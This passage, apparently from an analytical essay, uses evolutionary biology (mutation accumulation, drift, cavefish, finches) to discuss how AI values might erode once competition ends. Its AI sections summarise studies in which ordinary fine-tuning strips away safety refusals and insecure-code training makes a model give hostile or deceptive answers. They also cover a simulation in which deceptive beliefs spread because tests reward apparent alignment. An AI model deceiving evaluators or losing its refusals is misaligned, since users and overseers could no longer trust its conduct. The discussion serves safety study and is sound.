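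Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test and found that it did not reliably measure growth. The evolved bacteria respired less than their ancestor even on glucose, although their competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70% after 20,000 generations. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the bacteria respired without growing. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly. The table compares the evolved bacteria's growth on other foods with the ancestor's. Some of its counts were calculated by subtraction from the paper's totals.

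| | Faster than the ancestor | Slower than the ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 generations, normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 generations, mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 generations, normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 generations, mutators | 39 | 115 |

After 20,000 generations on glucose, the bacteria had more often improved than deteriorated on the alternative foods. Some mutations that helped on glucose evidently helped more generally. Large losses appeared only by 50,000 generations, and mainly in the mutator strains, as mutation accumulation predicts. Five of the seven mutator strains had declined on almost every alternative food.

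Leiby and Marx also tested whether mutations had reduced growth by loosening the folds of proteins. One mutator population had 513 protein-changing mutations by generation 40,000. Loosely folded proteins hold together better in the cold, so if they were the cause, cooling should restore some growth. Lowering the temperature from 37 to 30 degrees restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases where mutators had lost it completely, which means many of the lost abilities were still present but damaged. It did so in only 6 of 23 cases among the other strains.

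Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, accepted most of this revision of his own earlier work. He calculated that, at the ancestor's mutation rate of about one mutation per thousand genomes copied, only a handful of neutral mutations would have become fixed by the time the early losses appeared. Those losses still look like side effects of selection. The effects of accumulated mutations took 25 years to show, and will probably take much longer in populations with a normal mutation rate. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, a review of why species specialise, list the two E. coli studies as rival tests whose results differ with the time elapsed and the method of measurement.

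Antibiotic resistance followed a different pattern in the same bacteria. Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, tested all 12 lineages against 15 antibiotics after 2,000 and 50,000 generations without the drugs. Resistance had clearly fallen in 180 of the 360 comparisons and clearly risen in 18. On a logarithmic scale, resistance fell less than half as much over the last 48,000 generations as it had over the first 2,000, and mutators had lost no more resistance than the other lineages. Lamrabet and colleagues concluded that the losses were side effects of mutations that helped the bacteria grow.

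Even this tendency depends on circumstances. Lamrabet and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Knöppel and colleagues, who kept 52 bacterial populations without antibiotics for 500 to 1,000 generations. In 520 comparisons, resistance fell three times and rose 18 times. Lamrabet and colleagues could not say which of the many differences in strain, food and duration between the experiments explains the contrast.

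Restoring selection doesn't necessarily restore the trait. Card, LaBar and colleagues (2019), in *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance*, exposed four of Lenski's lineages to antibiotics after 50,000 generations without them. The lineages differed unpredictably in how much resistance they could regain in one round of selection, and most did no better than their ancestor despite starting lower. By generation 2,000, one lineage had become less able to evolve resistance to tetracycline although its existing resistance was almost unchanged, so a test of resistance alone would have missed the loss.

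### Genetic load and relaxed selection in humans

Genetic load is the loss of average fitness that harmful variants cause in a population, compared with the fitness it would have without them. Suppose that in each generation mutation turns one copy in 100,000 of a gene into a harmful version, and selection removes 10% of the harmful copies. Their frequency settles where the two balance, at 0.00001/0.1, or one copy in 10,000. Weaker selection would raise this frequency. The ratio has the same form as $b/k$ in the earlier model, with mutation as the bias and selection as the correction.

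If medicine now makes the variant ten times less harmful, selection removes only 1% of the harmful copies each generation, and their frequency rises to one in 1,000. Average fitness is no lower than before, since the harmful copies are ten times as common but do a tenth of the damage. But if the medicine became unavailable, the damage would be ten times what it was originally. The rise takes on the order of a hundred generations, so neither it nor the added vulnerability would be easy to notice at first.

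Each human baby has about 70 new mutations. The geneticist James Crow warned in the 1990s that modern living conditions were letting harmful ones accumulate, and Michael Lynch has since developed the argument. If selection stopped entirely, fitness would fall in each generation by the number of new mutations multiplied by their average effect when inherited from one parent. Chebib and colleagues report an estimate, based on experiments with invertebrates, that this decline would be at least 1% and perhaps 5% per generation. At those rates, fitness would fall by between 8% and 34% over 200 years, or about eight generations.

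Their own mouse data suggest a much smaller figure. Humans have nearly twice as many mutations per generation at each position in the DNA as mice, so Chebib and colleagues scaled the mouse result up to 0.38% per generation, or about 3% in 200 years. They think even this is too high for several reasons:

- They had inbred the mice, so harmful mutations often came from both parents. People usually inherit a new mutation from only one, which may halve its effect.
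- Selection on humans has weakened but has not stopped. Family sizes still vary, and people still choose partners.
- Much of the damage comes from mutations with large effects, which weak selection removes.
- The strain of mice they used has unusually active pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places, so it may mutate more than humans do.

These are good reasons to doubt the higher estimates, but the experiment was not precise enough to exclude the lower end of the range. The largest loss compatible with the mouse data, 0.7%, scales up in the same way to about 1.2% per generation before any of these deductions. Chebib and colleagues also note that mutations might reduce the mice's fitness more if they had to use their full range of behaviour. The experiment measured fitness only in a comfortable laboratory, where accumulated damage would be easiest to overlook.

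The load also depends on how a population reproduces. *Survival of the simplest in microbial evolution* (Held, Klemmer and Lässig, 2019) models microbes that do not exchange genes. In the model, the load grows with the square of the number of genes, because each extra gene weakens selection on all the others. Exchanging genes above a threshold rate removes this extra load. Humans mix their genes in every generation and largely escape it.

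### Harmless updates to AI systems

For an AI lineage, the nearest counterpart of a harmful mutation is an update that developers make for another purpose but that happens to weaken a value. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, is the simplest case to study. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues took chat models that usually refused harmful requests, fine-tuned them on ordinary instruction-following examples, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to about 5% of the requests before fine-tuning and more than 30% after. For a small version of Meta's Llama 2, the share rose from under 1% to between 16% and 19%.

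Both models are long out of date, and the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Later work on the cause may apply more widely. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda, Lyu and colleagues found that safety training had mainly changed the first few words of a model's answers, which determine whether it begins with a refusal. Further training easily reversed that change. When the researchers restricted changes to the opening words during fine-tuning, the models kept much more of their safety behaviour. Safety behaviour that depends on a few opening words is fragile in the same way as the less robust virus.

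The content of the training also matters, which has no equivalent in random mutation. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The degradation in the model's values therefore depended on what the examples implied about whoever wrote them.

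The parallel with mutation accumulation fails because these updates are optimised. Unlike mutation, training searches for changes that improve performance on its examples, and it either leaves unchanged or disturbs whatever the examples do not test. If a developer fine-tuned fifty copies of a model on similar data, they would probably all move in a similar direction. The average would change a great deal and the variance very little, so the Bateman–Mukai formulas would estimate a huge number of tiny mutations that never occurred.

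Lenski's bacteria are a closer comparison than the mice because, like AI systems, they face strong selection for one ability while others go untested. Their losses of antibiotic resistance seem most relevant. These were side effects of beneficial mutations, arrived early and did not depend on the number of mutations. If AI values erode in this way, the number of updates will be a poor guide to the damage, and one update for a very different purpose could matter more than fifty similar ones. The growth results suggest that side effects are not always harmful, since for thousands of generations the bacteria got better at using foods they never encountered.

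Developers could run their own version of the mouse experiment. They would copy one model into many lines, repeatedly update each line for randomly chosen ordinary purposes without any safety testing, and then compare the lines with the original. This would measure the bias $b$ and the noise $\sigma$ for each value of interest, but only for the kinds of update included. Unlike Chebib and colleagues, developers could keep the original unchanged and run the same tests on it at any time. They could also usefully measure how much retraining each line needs to recover, since Card and colleagues found that a lineage can lose the capacity to recover before the trait itself changes.

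Partial testing may not prevent decay. Visher and Boots describe a theory by Tadeusz Kawecki and Michael Whitlock in which a species that lives in several environments loses fitness in each. Each generation meets only one environment, so selection has fewer chances to remove mutations that are harmful in the others. A developer who tests a hundred dispositions in rotation would have a similar problem, because an update could weaken one several versions before anyone tested it again.

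This kind of decay can erode bad values as well as good ones. A settled disposition to deceive also has many parts, since the system has to track what other people know and remain consistent, so updates made for other purposes could disrupt it just as they disrupt refusal. Either way, the model would probably fall back on habits from its earlier training, which might be better or worse than what it lost.

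After competition ends, developers under less pressure might test their models less and so correct fewer of these changes. But competition is also the reason for many updates, and a model that nobody updates accumulates no changes in its weights. Seemingly harmless updates would do the most damage if developers kept improving their models' abilities but stopped checking their values.

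## Random drift

A lineage's values can change even if its updates do no harm on average, because chance helps decide which versions leave successors. Biologists describe this with the Wright–Fisher model, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. The population always has $N$ members. Each member of a new generation copies one parent drawn at random from the previous generation, which then disappears. Some parents leave several copies and others none. This is the haploid version, for organisms with one copy of each gene, and it also suits AI versions that each derive from a single predecessor.

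*Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) represents selection as a bias in the random draw towards some variants. Without that bias, every variant is neutral, meaning that it has no effect on how many descendants a member leaves, and chance alone changes the frequencies. The work also remarks that "diffusion" would have been a better name than "drift". "Drift" can wrongly suggest that the population is moving in a particular direction. The economist Robin Hanson uses "drift" more broadly, for cultural change that selection no longer keeps adaptive.

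### Results for a population of N

Three results follow from the sampling rule.

**Takeover.** Eventually, every living member will descend from one of the original $N$. No member had an advantage, so each was equally likely to be that ancestor. A new neutral variant starts in one member, so it takes over with probability $1/N$. A neutral variant with a share $p$ of the population takes over with probability $p$.

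**Replacement.** Suppose each new member has a probability $\mu$ of carrying a new neutral variant. Then $N\mu$ of them arise per generation, and each takes over with probability $1/N$. The rate at which new variants replace old ones is

$$N\mu \times \frac{1}{N} = \mu$$

so it equals the mutation rate, whatever the size of the population.

**Diversity.** Let $H$ be the chance that two different members carry different variants. Two members of the new generation copied the same parent with probability $1/N$, and then they are identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two of the parents did. On average, without new mutations,

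$$H_{\text{next}} = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)H$$

With mutation, the loss and the supply of variants eventually balance. The table shows the result for a mutation rate of 1%.

| | 20 members | 2,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| New variants per generation | 0.2 | 20 |
| Chance that each takes over | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Replacements per generation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Long-run chance that two members differ | 29% | 98% |

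A large population keeps far more variety than a small one, but in the long run both replace their variants at the same rate. Lahti and colleagues report that biologists traditionally explained neutral trait loss by recurrent mutation together with drift. If most new variants weaken an unused trait and selection doesn't act on them, each replacement will usually weaken it a little more, and a larger population doesn't slow the decay.

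### Twenty model variants

Suppose that competition stops when there are 20 AI systems, all different. In each generation, developers make 20 new versions, each from a randomly chosen parent, and nothing else changes. The chance that a given system has no successor is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so about seven of the 20 variants disappear in the first generation. After 50 generations, the remaining diversity is

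$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8% of the original. In roughly four worlds out of five, a single variant will already have taken over completely.

If 20 equally common variants have caution scores from 1 (most reckless) to 20 (most careful), the average score is 10.5. Drift favours neither end, so the expected average remains 10.5 however long it continues. But once only one variant is left, the average is that variant's score, and all 20 scores are equally likely. The final score has only a one in five chance of being between 9 and 12, and it is as likely to be 1 as 10. The expected change of zero is therefore a very misleading guide to the outcome.

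Identical running copies still count as one system, but the number of systems is the wrong $N$ when a new model learns from text that its predecessor wrote. For this case, *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats the sample that the new model trains on as the Wright–Fisher population. In its experiments, trained networks departed from pure resampling because they made errors and had preferences of their own, but their behavior could be described as Wright–Fisher drift plus a measurable bias. These two terms are the noise and the $b$ of the earlier model, and the sample size controls the noise.

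*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) examines the same process in a simple model that predicts each word from the few before it. Each round fits the model to a body of text, keeps some of the documents, and has the model write the rest. Rare words can disappear without any selection against them, because the model happens not to produce them. A word that makes up one millionth of the text has a 37% chance of being missing from a batch of a million independently sampled words, and about a one in 22,000 chance of being missing from a batch of ten million. A word that has disappeared from the whole text cannot return unless the model reserves some probability for words it hasn't seen. Rare but important dispositions, such as how to behave in an emergency, could disappear in the same way if the sample happened to contain no example of them.

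### Isolated lines and the test for selection

Drift reduces variation within a population but increases the differences between isolated populations, because each loses different variants. In the example, the variance of caution scores within a world, averaged over many worlds, falls from about 33 to 2.6 over 50 generations, while the variance of the average score between worlds rises from zero to about 31. By then, all the systems in most worlds have the same score, but scores differ between worlds almost as much as they did among the original 20 systems.

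Contact between populations reduces this divergence. *Statistical field theory for dialectology* (2025) applies the idea to speakers who adopt the variant of a randomly chosen neighbour. A well-connected group of these speakers behaves approximately like a Wright–Fisher population, and several groups with some migration between them correspond to biologists' stepping-stone model. AI companies that train models on one another's published text would resemble these linked groups more than isolated ones.

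Biologists distinguish drift from selection by starting many isolated lines from the same ancestor, keeping them in the same conditions and comparing the results. Suppose that in each of 20 lines half the members carry variant A and half carry B, and that the researchers wait until every line has only one variant. Under drift, about ten lines should end with A. If 18 or more do, drift is a poor explanation, because the chance of that is about one in 5,000. A single line that ends with A is little evidence of selection, because drift would produce that result half the time. Cooper and Lenski used this reasoning when several of their bacterial populations lost the same functions.

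Parallel change across AI lineages does not prove selection, since lineages that learn from the same text can share a transmission bias. Developers can at least compare training runs that differ only in their random seed.

The test is weaker when there is only one history. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) describes methods that treat a word's changing frequency as a Wright–Fisher process and test whether it shows directional selection or drift. Telling them apart is difficult because any variant that takes over must have risen in frequency, whether or not anything favoured it.

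Laboratory colonies of zebra finches are a rough natural example of separate lines. *Zebra Finch Song Phonology and Syntactical Structure across Populations and Continents* reports that the colonies descend from birds caught in Australia within the last 150 years, and that they now differ genetically despite some exchange of birds. Males learn their songs imperfectly. In one aviary, 12% of song elements came from no identifiable tutor, and several other laboratory studies found error rates of about 50%. These rates are far higher than genetic mutation rates, so neutral variants of a learned trait could replace one another very quickly. The colonies are not proper replicates, though, because they began with different birds.

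### Eicher's simulation of model populations

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) applies these ideas to AI, using simulated populations of models that reproduce according to their test results. Each model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which is how good it looks to evaluators, and a true value, which is how good its effects are in the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive but its true value is negative. The correlation between signal and true value, $\rho$, measures how well the tests capture true value.

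A generation works as follows:

1. Every model takes a test. Each question activates some of its beliefs, and the model's score is based on the average signal of the active ones.
2. The program draws parents at random, with better odds for models that score higher. A parameter $\beta$ sets how much the score matters. At $\beta = 0$ it would not matter, and the draw would be the Wright–Fisher one.
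3. Each child copies its parent's beliefs. In some versions of the simulation, mutation then swaps a few of them for others from the pool of all possible beliefs.

True value never affects reproduction directly. It can change only by chance or because it is correlated with the signal.

Eicher ran each setting 50 times. In the simplest version, without mutation and with $\rho = 0$, final true value averaged −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. The average showed no clear movement while individual runs varied, as expected for a neutral trait under drift. With $\rho = 1$, the average was 0.40. The strength of selection made little difference. Across the whole range of $\beta$, average true value stayed between 0.17 and 0.23, and the share of deceptive beliefs between 19% and 21%. Stronger selection mainly made populations settle sooner.

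Eicher concludes that without mutation, drift is the main driver of change and the initial conditions strongly determine the outcome. The claim about initial conditions is convincing, because copying alone can change how common the existing beliefs are but can't add new ones. Once one model's descendants have taken over, the population's beliefs can't change any further.

The first half is less secure, because selection was active in these runs. With $\rho = 0$, a quarter of the beliefs should be deceptive at the start, but 35% were deceptive at the end. The share rose because the tests removed beliefs that looked bad, and half of those that looked good were harmful. Eicher reports no results from runs without selection, the case closest to a world after competition.

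Adding mutation gave selection new variants to act on. With $\beta = 15$, the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value did not improve and was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection. In the most elaborate version, combining mutation, tests that adapted to common deceptive beliefs, and evaluators whose judgement improved over time raised true value and reduced deception without lowering test scores. Eicher did not test these changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

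When 10% of the initial beliefs came from a deceptive cluster, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. The other clusters probably contained some deceptive beliefs too, so the real increase was less than 22 percentage points. Eicher also acknowledges that the beliefs in the simulation are separate and act independently, that every model holds the same number of them, and that all the evaluators are alike. Real dispositions are entangled, so losing one may change several others.

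### The song of the Bengalese finch

A trait can become more complex under relaxed selection. People in Japan have bred the Bengalese finch, a domesticated form of the white-rumped munia, for about 250 years. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* (Thomas and Kirby, 2018) says the breeders wanted white plumage, while *The domestication of the larynx* says they wanted birds that reproduced well in captivity. Neither describes selection for song, yet the song became much more complex. Wild munias sing their notes in a stereotyped order, while Bengalese finches vary the order in ways that are hard to predict.

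The biologist Kazuo Okanoya and his colleagues found that the difference is partly inherited. They had each kind of bird raise the other's chicks. Munia chicks could learn only a narrow range of songs, but Bengalese chicks learned a much wider range and added variations of their own.

In *Rethinking the natural selection of human language* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposes that song in captivity no longer had to identify the species, defend a territory or attract a mate, so mutations that weakened its innate control accumulated and spread by drift. As this control loosened, other brain systems began to influence singing, and the song came to depend on what a bird heard, whom it lived with and what it attended to. On this account, the decay of an innate constraint made the song richer. Deacon suggests that a similar loosening helped make human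 language possible, and he points to babies' babbling, which has few innate limits on which sound follows which.

There are several other explanations, and some of them involve selection:

- Female munias and Bengalese finches both prefer complex songs. Breeders decide which birds to pair, but Thomas and Kirby note that pairs breed more efficiently when the male sings a more complex song.
- Wild munias need a simple, recognisable song where closely related species live nearby. In Taiwan, researchers found more complex songs in places with fewer such species. This supports the idea that selection had kept the song simple, but it doesn't show that drift made it complex.
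- Bengalese finches have lower levels of a stress hormone that can interfere with the development of the brain's song system.
- O'Rourke, Martins and colleagues, in *Capturing the Effects of Domestication on Vocal Learning Complexity*, centre their explanation on glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells and has a role in song learning.

Thomas and Kirby think relaxed selection, hormones and female preference worked together. *Vocal learning* reports that the domesticated birds' songs are less predictable partly because the birds copy their tutors less accurately, which is a reason not to see the change purely as an improvement.

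Genetic evidence supports a mixture of causes too. For *To Tame a Songbird* (2025), Farias-Virgens, Peede and colleagues, including Deacon and Okanoya, sequenced the genomes of 11 birds of each kind. The domesticated birds had lost variation overall, which the researchers attribute to drift, because few birds founded the population and breeders kept it in small groups. But they also found regions where selection seemed to have spread particular variants in the domesticated birds alone. Some of these regions contain genes that affect dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation and song. However, the researchers chose the highest-scoring 5% of the genome as candidates, which would pick out some regions even without selection. The finches were also domesticated only once, so nobody can compare replicate lines to see how often the song would have become complex.

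If AI values responded like the finches' song, a disposition that strong selection had kept rigid would become more flexible once selection relaxed. A system's conduct would then depend more on the users and texts it encountered. That could make the system more thoughtful or easier to corrupt, and the finch evidence does not show which.

### What drift would mean for values

If 15 of 20 systems are honest when competition stops, and chance alone then determines which have successors, the population eventually becomes entirely honest with probability 75% and entirely dishonest with probability 25%. These probabilities are the same however much better honesty is, unless the difference affects which systems get copied. Even then, an advantage well below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of systems, barely changes them.

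The outcome of drift therefore depends heavily on when competition stops. Suppose competition is spreading a deceptive variant that one system in 20 carries now and 12 in 20 will carry in a few years. The variant's chance of taking over by drift is 5% if competition stops now and 60% if it stops in a few years. If competition has already eliminated every variant but one, drift has no effect until new variants arise, and the outcome depends on which new variants those are.

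Developers rarely choose a model to build on at random. They may choose the cheapest or the most familiar, which has the same effect on values as a random draw only if cost and familiarity are unrelated to values. If cheaper models tend to be less careful, choosing by price selects against care, even though nobody intends it.

Copying could also be less random than in the Wright–Fisher model. If an agreement gave every existing system exactly one successor per generation, sampling would no longer change the mix. Apart from new changes, the 20 systems would keep all their variety, but five of them would still be dishonest.

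## Loss of traits that carry a cost

Neutral mutations remove a useless trait slowly. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, one birth in a million brings a mutation that disables the trait. If the trait has no effect on fitness, such a mutation takes over about once in a million generations, by the replacement rule of the previous section. If keeping the trait lowers fitness by 1%, a mutant without it has a 1% advantage. Its chance of taking over is about twice that advantage, or 2%, instead of 1 in 10,000. A takeover then begins about once in 5,000 generations, 200 times as often. Population size also starts to matter. In a population of 100,000, the trait that lowers fitness would be lost ten times sooner, while the neutral one would last as long as before.

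Field data show a similar gap. Lahti and colleagues cite a study of trembling aspen, a tree that can spread without seeds, in which accumulating mutations reduced sexual fitness by between 0.01% and 0.1% a year. They contrast this slow decay with cases such as a freshwater worm whose resistance to cadmium collapsed within 9 to 18 generations of a cleanup. Non-resistant worms from cleaner water probably bred with the survivors, so selection may not fully explain the loss.

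### Constitutive and contingent costs

Lahti and colleagues call a cost constitutive if an organism bears it in every environment, simply by having the trait. Resistance to insecticide in *Culex* mosquitoes has such a cost. Resistant mosquitoes make an altered version of an enzyme that their nervous system needs. The insecticide can't disable the altered enzyme, but the enzyme also works less well. The mosquitoes grow into smaller adults, survive the winter less often and fall to predators more often. These disadvantages are present in sprayed areas, where the protection outweighs them, and they continue after spraying stops, when resistance no longer has a benefit.

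A trait's constitutive cost can shrink while the trait is still useful, because selection favours further mutations that reduce it. In a population of potato beetles in New England, one of the costs of insecticide resistance declined between 1999 and 2005, apparently for this reason. An old trait may outlast a recent one after selection relaxes, because its cost has had more time to fall.

A contingent cost arises only in particular environments. In Hawaii, a parasitic fly finds male Polynesian field crickets by their song. Johnson and colleagues report that on the island of Kauai, a mutation that removes the singing structures from the males' wings rose from near zero to 91% in 16 to 20 generations. The fly does not live in the crickets' native range, so silence brings no such protection there. Silent males wait near singing males and intercept the females, so the advantage of silence would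 shrink if song disappeared.

The two kinds can be hard to separate. In *Parallel and costly changes to cellular immunity*, researchers bred fruit flies for resistance to a parasitic wasp, then split each population and kept one half on plentiful food and the other on little. Within five generations, the flies on little food had lost much of their resistance. The defence presumably uses resources in both conditions, but losing them does more harm when food is scarce.

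Antagonistic pleiotropy can remove a trait even if keeping it barely reduces fitness, because a mutation that destroys the trait can spread if it is beneficial in other ways. Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman (2024), in *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis*, describe a clear case in *Vibrio fischeri*, a glowing bacterium that lives inside squid. When researchers repeatedly passed it through a new species of squid, mutations in a single regulatory gene made it better at colonising the new host and worse at living outside one. Brockhurst and colleagues expect such losses to be faster and more repeatable than mutational decay, since selection will favour similar mutations in separate populations. They expect trade-offs to dominate early and mutational decay later.

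### Why cavefish lost their eyes

The Mexican tetra is a river fish with a blind, pale form that lives in at least 30 caves. The two forms still interbreed, so biologists can trace the genes that separate them. For decades, biologists have debated three explanations for the blindness.

One explanation for eye loss in cavefish is that mutations accumulated in genes that no longer mattered. The German biologist Horst Wilkens has defended this view for about fifty years, pointing out that eye size varies more among recent cave colonists and hybrids than among river fish. *De Novo Sequencing of Astyanax mexicanus Surface Fish and Pachón Cavefish Transcriptomes* supports it, finding that about a third of the proteins with drastic changes in cavefish may be active in the eye. However, *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* argues that mutation alone would take a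 long time to blind a whole population, and that sighted fish keep arriving in many caves. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, answer that some models with several genes allow enough time. They add that immigration also increases variation, which weakens Wilkens's main argument.

A second explanation is that eyes waste energy. Cavefish embryos begin to build eyes, which then degenerate, so there is probably little saving during development. But the tissue that processes vision uses a lot of energy, and direct measurements suggest that an adult fish would save a substantial amount by doing without it. Cavefish save energy in other ways too. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, found that they use 27% less energy than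 surface fish because their metabolism no longer rises by day, although this figure doesn't measure the energy an eye uses. Saving energy can't explain eye reduction in every cavefish. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes cavefish that generate strong electric fields, which can use up to a quarter of an individual's energy budget. Food is evidently not scarce for these fish, yet their eyes have shrunk.

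The third explanation is antagonistic pleiotropy. A signalling protein called sonic hedgehog helps lay out the embryo's head. Stronger signalling kills lens cells but also produces more taste buds, which could help a fish find food in the dark. Selection for taste would then remove the eyes as a side effect. A similar argument applies to a tendency to swim towards vibrations. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* reports that in darkness, surface fish with this tendency outcompete those without it, but not in the light.

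#### The genetic evidence

Crosses between the two forms can test whether selection reduced the eyes. Eye size varies widely in the second generation, so researchers can see which stretches of cave DNA go with smaller eyes. If ten stretches affected eye size and each were equally likely to increase or decrease it, the chance that all ten cave versions would decrease it would be 1 in 1,024. According to *Parallel reduction in expression, but no loss of functional constraint*, Protas and colleagues found in 2007 that the cave versions consistently reduced eye size, whereas some of those affecting pigment increased it and others decreased it. They inferred selection against eyes but not against pigment.

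Random mutations also tend to shrink a working eye, so they could produce a consistent direction of change without any selection, which weakens the inference. The pigment result is some evidence against this explanation, because random damage should reduce pigment too. Even if selection did remove the eyes, the test can't show whether it acted on the eyes themselves or on something linked to them, such as taste.

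Newer work looks for the traces that selection leaves in DNA when it spreads a variant quickly. Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, sequenced 248 fish from 18 caves and 8 surface sites. These traces covered about 21% of the genome in cave populations and 14% in surface populations, and the affected genes included many for eyes and light detection. The selected variants were on average 150,000 to 190,000 generations old, close to the estimated date when the fish entered the caves. This fits rapid selection much better than slow decay, but it is not decisive, because a variant's age does not show when it spread and a small founding population can leave similar traces. The researchers corrected for past population size, but their method still flagged some 3,700 genes in an average cave population, about one gene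 in seven.

If the side-effect explanation is right, cave traits should share genes. In a 2026 preprint, *Cave evolution on repeat*, Richards, Moran and colleagues crossed surface fish with fish from three caves and mapped eye loss, sleep loss, feeding and body fat. Separate cave lineages shared about 43% of the regions linked to eye loss, but these regions overlapped little with those for sleep or metabolism. However, *Analysis of multi-trait evolution across independently evolved cavefish populations* found that many cave traits vary together in hybrids, often in the same pairs in different caves. The two findings could both be right, since mapping misses genes with small effects and the studies did not measure exactly the same traits. Richards and colleagues did not measure taste buds, so their result does not rule out the sonic hedgehog account.

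Culver and colleagues conclude that selection and neutral mutation both contributed, and object that most tests look for only one of them. Selection plausibly acted first, and neutral mutations accumulated afterwards. *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes* describes North American cavefish of another family that fit the later stage. In two lineages of one species group, mutations have disabled different sets of light-related genes, 13 in one lineage and 25 in the other, as expected if mutations strike at random once vision is gone.

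The threespine stickleback is a simpler case. Sea-living sticklebacks have bony plates that protect them from predatory fish. In lakes, where there are fewer such predators, many populations have lost most of their armour. Growing plates slows the development of young fish in fresh water but not in salt water, possibly because fresh water contains fewer of the minerals they need. Separate lake populations lost plates and pelvic spines through changes in the same two genes, *eda* and *pitx1*, a repeated pattern that drift is unlikely to produce.

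### How common are trade-offs?

Biologists who study adaptation usually find trade-offs among mutations that selection has already favoured, which is a biased sample. Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, avoided this by letting mutations accumulate in *E. coli* under very weak selection. They isolated 80 single mutations and measured how each changed growth on 11 carbon sources, which form 55 pairs. This gave 4,400 combinations of a mutation and a pair of sources. In about 46% of them, the mutation affected growth on both sources. The effects were in the same direction in 35% and in opposite directions in 11%, compared with about 16% in opposite directions if the measured effects had been paired at random.

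The 11% is a share of comparisons, not of mutations. Of the 80 mutations, 72 were antagonistic for at least one pair of foods, typically for six of the 55 pairs. Sane and colleagues also counted changes in growth below 5% as no effect, but a 1% disadvantage is more than enough to remove a trait from a large population. Their experiment therefore shows that large trade-offs are uncommon between any two given foods, but not that a mutation is likely to be free of trade-offs.

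Trade-offs seem much more common when the lost ability is a response to change. Kvitek and Sherlock (2013), in *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks*, followed three yeast populations for 448 generations in a vessel with a steady, limited supply of glucose. Of the 117 mutations they detected, over half fell in three signalling networks that adjust growth to conditions, and most of the mutations probably disabled the protein. One gene mutated independently 19 times. The lost systems included those that halt growth under stress or when food runs out, and cells that never pause do better when the food supply is steady.

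The researchers then starved 18 of the evolved strains, and all 18 died faster than the ancestor. They also tested nine mutations individually. Four reduced survival under starvation, and three of those four were already known to be beneficial in the steady vessel, so the faster death was partly a direct trade-off and not just the accumulated damage of several changes.

### The guppies that became more resistant

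A trait with a known cost may not decline when the need for it is removed. Dargent, Scott and colleagues (2013) moved guppies from a stream in Trinidad to four streams that had no guppies and were free of a common skin parasite. Defence against parasites uses resources, so resistance was expected to fall. After one and two years, the researchers bred fish from the old and new sites for two generations in the laboratory, to remove the effects of upbringing, and then infected them. Resistance had risen in three of the four streams and had not changed significantly in the fourth.

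The probable reason is that the move also took the guppies away from their main predators. Where predators are common, guppies do best by breeding early, and long-term defences bring little benefit. Where predators are rare, living longer is an advantage, and resistance seems to come with it. Consistent with this, *Pace of life predicts parasite resistance and fecundity tolerance* (Evanov, Rovenolt and colleagues, 2026) found that laboratory-reared females from upper river courses, which have fewer predators, had milder infections than females from lower courses, though it is unclear how much of the difference is genetic. *Parting ways* (2015) found that after 8 to 12 generations without the parasite, females had become more resistant, while males, which were more resistant to begin with, had barely changed.

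The experimenters meant to relax one source of selection but relaxed two. An end to competition among AI systems would also change several things, such as how fast developers release models, how much they spend on testing and who pays for the computation, so knowing that a value carries a cost would not be enough to predict whether AI systems would keep it.

### Pressures on AI that need no rivals

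After competition ends, any remaining selection on AI values comes from people and training methods. Training for task performance adjusts a model's weights towards whatever scores well, so it can wear down a disposition that lowers the score even if no other system exists. The variants under selection are the slightly different weights that one model could have, not rival products.

Computation would also still be limited. A system that considers side effects before acting uses more computation than one that doesn't, and someone has to pay for the chips and electricity. The fruit fly results suggest that such extra demands matter most when resources are scarce. An agreement that ended competition by capping computation could therefore make dispositions that use more of it harder to keep.

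Weight decay is a training penalty on large parameters, which developers use mainly to help models generalise. In its common form, each training step multiplies every parameter by

$$1 - \eta\lambda$$

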